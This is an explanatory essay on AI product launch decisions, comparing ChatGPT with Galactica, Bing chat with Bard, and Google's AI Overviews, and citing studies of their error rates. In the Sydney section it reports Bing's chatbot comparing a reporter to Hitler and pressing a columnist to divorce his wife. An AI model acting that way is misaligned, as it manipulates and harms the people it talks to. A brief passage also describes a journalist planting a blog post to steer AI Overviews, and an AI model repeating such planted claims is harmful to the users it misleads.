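OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). It reached a million users in five days. Figures for the first two months vary. People with knowledge of the numbers told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, while VentureBeat cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users.

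ChatGPT also drew criticism. An article in Communications of the ACM pointed out that it made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. Some researchers accused OpenAI of recklessness, and New York City's schools banned the chatbot. But unlike Galactica, ChatGPT had millions of users who liked it enough to keep using it anyway.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with some chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November 2022, executives told surprised staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a February 2023 New York Times article, gives two reasons, both from unnamed insiders. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4, and they thought feedback on the old model would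 help improve the new one. ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff were told. If that count is exact, executives told them on about the day Meta withdrew Galactica.

In a June 2026 Reuters article republished by Inside Retail, four people familiar with the matter identified the rival as Anthropic. They said Altman had rushed ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and by 2026 the two companies were bitter competitors, so the sources may have remembered the rivalry as more important than it was. But the 2023 report had already described the same worry and the same two-week deadline.

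Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished after watching other companies' bots fail, according to techyes (2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast what they called the deciding vote for an early release, and Altman agreed with him. Managers also told staff not to call the release a product launch, according to an anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

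People at an entrant also worried about failing in public, but its leaders worried more about coming second. We would expect this from a firm weighing the gains and losses of release with little existing business to lose. It also shows that competition between entrants can make one of them hurry, even with no incumbent involved.

After ChatGPT succeeded, Altman began to fear that hype would provoke regulators or lead people to expect too much of later releases, two people told The New York Times. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet.

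### LeCun's argument

In late January 2023, LeCun tweeted that established companies have "less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" from releasing flawed demos. In the same tweet, quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*, he said that Google and Meta could have released something like ChatGPT but chose not to.

The argument is that a startup has more to gain and less to lose from releasing an imperfect product. A startup needs attention to attract investors, and within about two months of ChatGPT's launch OpenAI had agreed a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Meta did not need to attract investors' attention. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* similarly argued that Meta was much more exposed than a startup to regulators, government investigations and bad press.

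LeCun had reason to defend his employer, since the public had come to think OpenAI was far ahead. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that in the same month he called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together". That concession weakens his argument, because a well-made product may do better whoever makes it. His claim that Meta won't release such things is also odd, because Meta had released two in the previous six months, Galactica and the chatbot BlenderBot 3. The claim fits Google better, since it had kept LaMDA behind a waiting list.

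It is also unclear whether people expected more accuracy from Meta. The company was established in social networks but new to tools for scientists, and few people would have stopped using Instagram because Galactica made up a paper. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, instead attributed part of the reaction to widespread distrust of Meta. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway, and gave the example of Stability AI, which had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards and faced little criticism.

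Ng also explains the harsh reaction to Galactica by reputation, but he attributes it to people's low opinion of Meta. A false answer from Google would hurt for the opposite reason, because people expected Google's answers to be accurate. If Ng is right, Galactica is weak evidence of how a trusted company would fare. His comparison with Stable Diffusion is loose, since people don't expect a generated picture to be true.

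### What else differed

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | scientists | anyone |
| Promise | a new interface for science | a "research preview" with listed limitations |
| Training | base model, with some example tasks mixed in | fine-tuned with RLHF |
| Format | articles and other documents | conversation |
| Unwanted requests | a filter that also blocked legitimate topics | a model trained to refuse, plus a filter |
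| Company's record | BlenderBot 3's racist remarks, distrust of Facebook | a popular image generator, DALL-E 2 |

The first five differences could explain the two receptions even if nobody had known which company made which product. Scientists need real references and are well placed to notice fake ones, while someone who asks for a poem or a joke may not care whether it is true. Both companies warned about hallucination, so a disclaimer alone was clearly not enough to prevent a bad reception. But Meta also promised more, by offering a tool that could write encyclopedia articles.

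The format of a model's output affects how much damage an error can do. A false article in scientific style can circulate as if a scientist had written it, while a false reply in a conversation is easier to challenge. OpenAI presented ChatGPT's ability to answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes as a main benefit of the conversational format.

RLHF probably made ChatGPT much better. OpenAI's trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the model, which supplied the human feedback. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. An earlier OpenAI model wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Taylor said that one purpose of the Galactica demonstration was to learn what scientists would ask, which would have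 been useful for this kind of training. Meta had therefore opened Galactica to the public without first completing this training, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

At least one reviewer valued ChatGPT's refusals. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, a Jewish reporter who had been disappointed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was happy to find some guardrails.

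All six differences favoured ChatGPT, so one pair of cases cannot show which of them mattered. Separating their effects would require another case from the same month, such as an unknown startup releasing a science model with Galactica's flaws, or Meta releasing a chatbot as good as ChatGPT.

Other launches from 2022 weakly suggest that the product mattered more than the company, though they don't rule out some extra hostility to Meta. Meta's BlenderBot 3 was, like ChatGPT, a chatbot for the general public, but it flopped, so the format and audience were not enough for success. Yet Meta kept it online with tighter limits, so the company's name did not make withdrawal inevitable. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and generated almost no interest, according to techyes, which suggests that OpenAI's name did little to make ChatGPT popular.

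LeCun's argument works better as an explanation of what the companies did next. Meta itself took Galactica down, and Pineau said it wanted to make sure that people were not misled. But Meta also had little to gain from keeping a research demonstration online while it brought bad press every day, whereas OpenAI was gaining users and investors even as people complained about ChatGPT.

### Meta's release policy after Galactica

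Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, and required researchers to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun replied that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model available to everyone. Within about a week, someone had leaked Llama's weights, or parameters, which let others run the model without Meta's approval.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Fast Company Middle East called this a reversal and attributed Meta's new willingness to take risks to the race that ChatGPT had started. LeCun argued that open models would keep a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling the technology, and that wider access would help improve it.

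Releasing a model's weights probably carries less reputational risk than running a public demonstration, because other companies build the products and many of the embarrassing answers appear under their names. The risk of misuse may be greater, however. Meta took Galactica's website down after three days, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company that cared only about its reputation might therefore prefer to release weights, even though that is harder to undo.

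Meta later became less committed to openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that open models were safer and that Meta lost little by giving one away in such a competitive field. He then signalled that Meta would not open everything, as Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* described. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Zuckerberg promised, however, that open models would follow.

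In August, Meta said it was opening a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Fortune, 2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. When Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to open that model (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

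Two October releases reflect Meta's current policy. On October 12, the company introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers can access Muse Wonder through the company's servers. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open under a licence that lets many developers use the model free but limits commercial use. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, though behind the best Chinese ones.

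Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Meta now makes release decisions model by model, and its position relative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers seems to explain them better than any lasting fear of another Galactica.

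## Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard, 2023

Meta and OpenAI differed in size, fame and much else, so comparing Galactica with ChatGPT cannot show whether a company holds back because it is large or because it leads the market. Microsoft and Google are a better comparison. In February 2023 they announced chatbots on consecutive days, and both chatbots made things up. Both companies were household names, and Microsoft was the more valuable. But Google had 93% of the worldwide search market and Microsoft's Bing had 3%, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. If size or fame makes a company cautious, Microsoft should have been about as careful as Google, but if caution depends on what a company could lose in that market, Microsoft should have been bolder.

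### What each company stood to lose

When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the new Bing, he said the gross margin of search, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was "going to drop forever", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). Answers from a language model cost more to produce than a list of links. Microsoft had earned $11 billion from search the year before, and Nadella was willing to give up some of it for a chance at Google's business. He called the margin in search "incremental" for Microsoft, whereas Google had to "defend it all".

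Google had far more search revenue to lose than Microsoft. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, reported that search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. If AI answers cut the revenue from every search by 10%, Google would lose $16 billion a year and Microsoft $1.1 billion. Microsoft could more than recover its loss by taking one percentage point of market share from Google, which would still be worth about $1.5 billion at the lower rate. This estimate assumes that all searches are equally valuable, which they are not, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

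Nadella's argument was about revenue, and it doesn't show whether he thought Bing's users would forgive more errors than Google's. Microsoft knew that a chatbot could embarrass it. In 2016 it had released one on Twitter that quickly began producing racist content, and had to shut it down.

### Google's alarm after ChatGPT

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, someone in Google's management declared a "code red" and told employees to shift time and resources to AI projects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, denied that he had declared it, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to help. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks after ChatGPT came out, although other technology shares also fell that December. Google had not released a chatbot, so any part of the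 fall that ChatGPT caused was a cost of waiting.

Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms from new products, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, while employees at Meta circulated memos asking for faster approval there. A Google presentation said the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Google was prepared to accept a higher chance of failure because delay had become more damaging.

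Pichai later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. If he is right, competition brought the launch forward by only a few months. But Google had already kept LaMDA from general release for about 18 months, so it might have waited longer than he estimated.

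### Bard and the James Webb telescope

*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Bard, an "experimental conversational AI service", on February 6, 2023. Only "trusted testers" could use it at first. It ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so Google could serve more people. Pichai promised that Google would use feedback and its own tests to make sure the answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

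One of his suggested uses was explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. In the sample answer, which Google also advertised on Twitter, Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on February 8, just before Google presented more AI features at an event in Paris. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

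Bard's wrong answer did not cause the whole fall in Alphabet's shares, though Kahn called it "a $100 billion mistake". Valetkevitch (2023) reported that the shares closed 7.7% lower on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.7%, as Federal Reserve officials warned of more interest rate rises. If Alphabet's shares had fallen by the same percentage as the Nasdaq, the company would still have lost about $22 billion in market value. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Apple and Amazon also fell and that Microsoft gave up its early gains.

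That leaves nearly $80 billion to be explained by news about Google, and the error was only part of that news. Google did not explain in Paris how or when it would build Bard into Search, while Microsoft had released a version of its new Bing the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search and had then rushed to catch up. King Lip, a strategist at a firm that owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business.

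Daily share prices cannot separate the effect of the error from that of the event, which followed soon after. It is also unclear how investors interpreted the error. They may have feared that people would trust Google less, as Dean and Pichai had warned staff in December. Or they may have seen it as a sign that Google was behind and rushing, in which case the same error would have hurt the share price little if Google had been ahead. Luria and Lip both talked mainly about the competition with Microsoft. By May, Alphabet's shares had risen above $122, from a low of $88 after ChatGPT's release, so investors evidently did not think that Bard had done lasting damage.

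### Errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft's demonstration of February 7 contained more errors than Google's, but the errors attracted little attention for about a week. In *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), published on dkb.blog, the independent AI researcher Dmitri Brereton checked the answers Bing gave in the demonstration. The worst errors were in Bing's summary of the clothing company Gap's quarterly results and its comparison of them with Lululemon's.

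| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's own report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap's adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap's adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap's adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap's sales forecast | growth in the low double digits | decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon's gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon's earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

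Bing made these errors while summarising published documents, so grounding did not prevent them. Brereton was less fair in mocking Bing for listing a short cord as a drawback of a cordless vacuum cleaner, because a corded version exists. Willison repeated the criticism, then acknowledged the corded version in a correction.

Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company expected mistakes "during this preview period" and needed feedback to improve the models. No sell-off like Alphabet's followed. This fits the idea that errors do more damage where people expect accuracy, since far more people relied on Google than on Bing. But Reuters caught Bard's error on a day when investors were already comparing the two companies, and Brereton's findings came out a week later. Investors also had less reason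 to care about Bing, which was a small part of Microsoft's business and had plenty of room to grow.

### The Sydney conversations

Microsoft opened the new Bing to selected people in 169 countries in the first week, and some of their conversations turned strange. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Fortune (2023) reported that it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, to divorce his wife. GeekWire reported that Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much he could not sleep afterwards.

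The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft explained some of Bing's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from its "designed tone". Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab", and reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI answers were positive.

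On February 17, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five turns. It then loosened the limits in steps and by March 25 allowed 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The new session limit was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so the company must have been relying on other improvements or accepting some odd replies.

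Microsoft kept Bing chat online throughout, whereas it had shut down an earlier chatbot in 2016 and Meta had withdrawn Galactica. With 3% of the search market, Microsoft had good reason to keep it running, because it had few users to lose and the attention might bring in more. Google opened Bard to the public later, so it could learn from Bing's problems. It limited the length of Bard's conversations from the start, and an Associated Press reporter who tried it in March saw none of the disturbing behaviour.

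### Warnings inside both companies

Employees at both companies had warned against release. Around May 2022, ethicists and others at Microsoft warned in internal documents that the company's planned chatbot relied on technology that could fill Facebook groups with false information, make people think less critically and leave society with fewer agreed facts. In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop Bard because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Both accounts come from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today.

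Google had also asked its staff to test Bard. One employee wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice "would likely result in serious injury or death", according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal. Almost 7,000 people saw an internal message from February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

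Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled the reviewers' assessment. Gennai gave Business Insider a different account, saying that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, which approved a limited experimental launch. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Google said that people widely recognised it had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits".

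Microsoft argued in its defence that people had to use the product before it could improve. In May, Microsoft (2023) wrote that responsible AI was at the centre of everything it built for Bing, and that "real-world testing and feedback" had been critical.

Much of the evidence about Google comes from leaked messages and unnamed employees, and the people most unhappy with a launch are probably the most likely to leak. Gennai's account is more favourable to Google, but in her version too, business leaders took part in the decision and the reviewers could only list risks. The warnings went beyond embarrassing mistakes like the one about a telescope, since a diver who follows bad advice could die. The "green lane" applied to reviews of potential harm, so competition seems to have weakened Google's caution about safety as well as embarrassment, though the guardrails and limits on Bard may have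 made up for some of this.

### What Microsoft gained

Microsoft gained almost no share of the search market. By July 2023, Bing's share was 2.8% and Google's had risen slightly to 93.1%, according to StatCounter figures that Kahn cites. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) reports that Nadella, testifying in October in the US government's antitrust case against Google, denied that AI had dramatically changed Bing's share. He had a reason to play down AI's effect, because the government argued that Google's deals to be the default search engine shut rivals out, while Google argued that chatbots had made search more competitive. StatCounter's figures support him, though, and he later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

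Market position could still explain Nadella's decision despite the disappointing result, because he acted on what he hoped for in February. The quality of the technology is a more serious challenge to this explanation, since a company with a better product has more reason to release it, whatever its market share. Microsoft was using a new OpenAI model, while Pichai compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars.

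Office software offers a partial check because Microsoft was the incumbent there. In March it announced Copilot, an assistant for its word processing, spreadsheet and slide programs, as Fortune (2023) noted. It tried Copilot with a small number of business customers first and did not open it to businesses generally until November. Microsoft had the same access to OpenAI's models in both markets, but it moved more slowly in office software, where it had more to lose. Two products from one company are a small sample, but they suggest that a company's market position affects release timing more than its size does.

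### How Google tried to lower expectations

At a staff meeting on March 2, an employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that are bad at keeping to facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied, "Bard is not search." He described Bard as a creative companion, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like search. When asked about the "demoralizing" first demonstration, he pointed out that Bard had not launched yet (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

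Google opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on March 21, without disclosing how many people it would let in. Its launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment" that complemented Search. A pop-up window warned users that Bard would not always get everything right, and a "Google it" button suggested searches for checking an answer. This time Google itself pointed out an error, noting in the post that a sample Bard answer about houseplants gave the wrong scientific name for one of them.

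In July, Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google's British business, told the BBC that people count on Google for accurate information and should use its search engine to check Bard's answers. Prakash (2023) observed in *Google U.K. boss says you can't trust its chatbot Bard* that Google acknowledged limitations on Bard's home page but did not include that advice there.

Google was trying to keep expectations of Bard low while maintaining high expectations of Search. This also suited its advertising business, because users who checked Bard's answers on Search returned to a page that could carry adverts.

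### Whether the labels worked

Pichai had called Bard experimental from the beginning, but Alphabet's shares still fell before the public could use the product. A warning can lower what users expect of an answer, but investors were judging whether Google could keep its business. Pichai's announcement also undercut the label by promising "fresh, high-quality responses" and using a factual question as an example, much as Meta had undercut its own disclaimers about Galactica.

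The labels may have worked better on users, since people who had joined a waiting list and clicked past a warning had less reason to feel misled. Visits to Bard's website grew from about 50 million in April to 142.6 million in June, and Google's share of search held up, so Bard's errors do not seem to have driven people away. But Bing's share hardly changed either, even though Microsoft had named its chatbot after its search engine and the chatbot had behaved far worse in public. Habit and default settings may protect a search engine regardless of what its owner calls the chatbot.

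The Bard name did not do much to separate the chatbot from Google. The chatbot's address was bard.google.com, Google introduced it as "an early experiment by Google", and headlines about its mistakes named the company. Hiding the connection would have protected Google better, but Bard would have lost the attention that Google's name brought. A company can still drop a separate product name, as Google did when it later renamed the chatbot Gemini.

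Microsoft tried to lower expectations after launching the new Bing. Nadella had presented it as a reinvention of search, but a week later Microsoft wrote that it was "not a replacement or substitute for the search engine". It is easier to keep a chatbot distinct from a search engine when people have to open the chatbot separately. In May 2023, Google showed generated answers on the search results page itself. Google also called these answers an experiment, but people already expected it to be right on that page.

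## Generated answers in Google Search and Google Maps, 2024–2026

Google had kept Bard on a separate website and told people it was not search. In May 2024, the company began showing generated answers in Search itself, giving everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and placed above the links on the results page. Google added generated answers to Maps in smaller steps. Both products use Google's Gemini models, and Americans trust maps apps at least as much as search engines, according to YouGov. However, a driver who follows a wrong turn finds out quickly and may get hurt, while someone who reads a false date in Search may never find out. If fear for its reputation guides Google's releases, we would expect the company to be more cautious with Maps.

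### How an AI Overview goes wrong

An AI Overview starts with a search. Google said in May 2024 that its ranking systems find relevant pages and a customised language model summarises them, with links. It said that because of this approach, which is a form of grounding, overviews generally don't make things up in the way that other language model products might.

But a summary can be wrong when the pages it draws on are unreliable. When someone asked how many rocks they should eat, Google's systems had little to retrieve because few serious pages address the question, a situation Google calls a "data void". The model treated a satirical article, republished on a geological software company's website, as serious advice. In another overview, the model drew on a discussion forum and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Both answers matched their sources, so checking them against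 the linked pages would not have exposed the errors.

The model can also misread a good source. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its inductees, but the overview said there was no record of his induction.

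Anyone can fill a data void on purpose. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had beaten other technology journalists in a hot dog eating championship he had invented. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples were searches people wouldn't realistically do.

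### The errors of May 2024

Screenshots of the rock and glue answers spread within days of the American launch. Google admitted that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up", but said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Before the launch, Google had tested the feature on typical queries and a share of live searches, and had asked testers to provoke failures. In its own tests, overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no accuracy figure for either.

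Testing on typical queries does little to prevent embarrassment. Practically nobody had asked Google about eating rocks before screenshots of its answer went viral, so a test sample was unlikely to include the question. People looking for funny answers ask strange questions on purpose and share only the worst results, so a product with good average accuracy can still fail publicly in its first week.

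Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and stopped showing overviews for some types of queries where they had not helped. It also added restrictions for health queries, and said it already aimed to avoid showing overviews for hard news. Google narrowed the product's scope but kept it running, as Microsoft had done with Bing chat.

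Google also reported that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene content, among other things. The figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because an overview can give a wrong date without violating these policies.

In June 2024, Liz Reid, who had become head of Search that March, discussed the errors at a company-wide meeting. She said it was important that "we don't hold back features just because there might be occasional problems", and that Google should fix problems as it found them. The quotation comes from Benzinga's *Google Search Chief Tells Employees 'Don't Hold Back Features'*, which summarizes a CNBC report.

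Eighteen months earlier, Jeff Dean had told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a startup because people rely on its answers. Google still believed they did when it explained the May errors, writing, "We know that people trust Google Search to provide accurate information". So lower expectations of accuracy cannot explain the change of attitude. Competition probably can, since ChatGPT and Bing chat had given Google more to lose by waiting. But Google also had a better product than in 2022. If overviews were as accurate as featured snippets, it had some reason to launch them even without a rival.

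### Accuracy on factual questions

In the most widely reported test, the AI startup Oumi checked AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Oumi searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. An OpenAI model compared each overview with the known answer, and one of Oumi's own models checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Overviews gave the correct answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

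The share of correct answers whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. According to Oumi, 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. One overview incorrectly gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum; the museum opened in May 1986. Of the overview's three sources, one did not mention the opening date, one was vague and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

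Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contained wrong answers and did not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version that Google produced. That answers the first objection but not the second. SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, and overviews may make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. However, Oumi's accuracy score covers only the answer, so an overview could pass with errors elsewhere in the text. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used, and it describes hand-checking that model on only 25 accurate overviews.

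Retrieval seems to reduce errors. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. If that figure is comparable with the 9% error rate Oumi measured with search, retrieval removed about two-thirds of the errors.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 queries that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. The pages didn't support 11% of the claims. Most of these unsupported claims weren't mentioned in the cited pages and could still have been true. The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims.

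An average overview contained about 13 claims, so 11% amounts to more than one unsupported claim per overview. Two graduate students checked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98, so the measurement looks sound. But half of the trending queries were about sport, so the sample is less typical than it sounds.

### Health answers

In January 2026, The Guardian reported several misleading AI Overviews about health. According to KFF, a health policy organisation, one wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Another described pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Others gave misleading information about liver blood tests that could have reassured people who were seriously ill. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reported that Google then removed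 the overviews from some of these searches. However, KFF found that similar searches could still bring them up.

A newspaper looking for bad answers cannot show how common they are. The best estimate so far comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), in which four Northwestern University researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians have written a scoring guide for every question. Each guide awards points for things a good answer should include and deducts points for specific errors. An OpenAI model marked the answers, after the researchers confirmed that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

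Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions and earned 38.2% of the available points, mostly because they left things out. Omissions are forgivable in a short summary, but the errors that physicians had predicted are more worrying. For 2,065 of the overviews, the scoring guide listed at least one false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. These were about 13% of all the overviews the researchers scored. In one example, the harmful advice was to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days.

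Overviews did better in emergencies. On 413 questions where the person needed urgent care, 94.9% of the overviews conveyed that need with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

HealthBench questions average 44 words, far longer than most searches, and physicians wrote the scoring guides with longer chatbot answers in mind. Both facts may make overviews look worse than they are in everyday use, although the main results held for shorter questions alone. Even so, errors in 13% of overviews are hard to reconcile with Google's figure of one policy violation in 7 million queries. The two figures come from different years and very different questions, but Google's policies, or its ways of detecting violations, probably also miss a lot of what a physician would call harmful.

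After correcting for the strictness of their checking model, Agnoli and colleagues also estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its sources recommended. Oumi found that 67% of claims were supported, and Xu and colleagues found 89%. The figures differ partly because Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google had linked to, not with whole pages, and partly because the health questions were longer and harder.

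Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Readers therefore cannot tell a good health answer from a bad one by whether it has links. The model may be writing mostly from what it learned in training, with the links added afterwards, but the study could not test this. Overviews left out sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

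*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), an earlier study of 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, casts some doubt on Google's comparison of AI Overviews with featured snippets. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. They could still be equally accurate on average, but only if both were wrong or misleading fairly regularly.

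### What a small error rate means at Google's volume

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. The number of wrong overviews depends on how many searches show an overview and how often overviews are wrong, and outsiders don't know either figure well. The table uses Oumi's error rate of 9% and a hypothetical rate of 1%, in case ordinary questions are much easier than the ones Oumi tested.

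| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per day | Wrong per day at 9% | Wrong per day at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.7%, as for trending queries | 1.9 billion | 170 million | 19 million |
| 50% | 6.8 billion | 620 million | 68 million |
| 100% | 13.7 billion | 1.2 billion | 140 million |

The New York Times reported tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which is possible only if overviews appear on a large share of searches. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports up to 225 billion a year, which matches the table's 50% row. Even at the lowest share in the table, Oumi's error rate gives about 7 million an hour.

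Google generates so many answers that waiting a few more months would not prevent public errors. Improving accuracy from 91% to 99% would cut wrong answers by almost 90% but still leave millions a day that people could screenshot. Further delay makes sense mainly if it prevents the most harmful or ridiculous answers.

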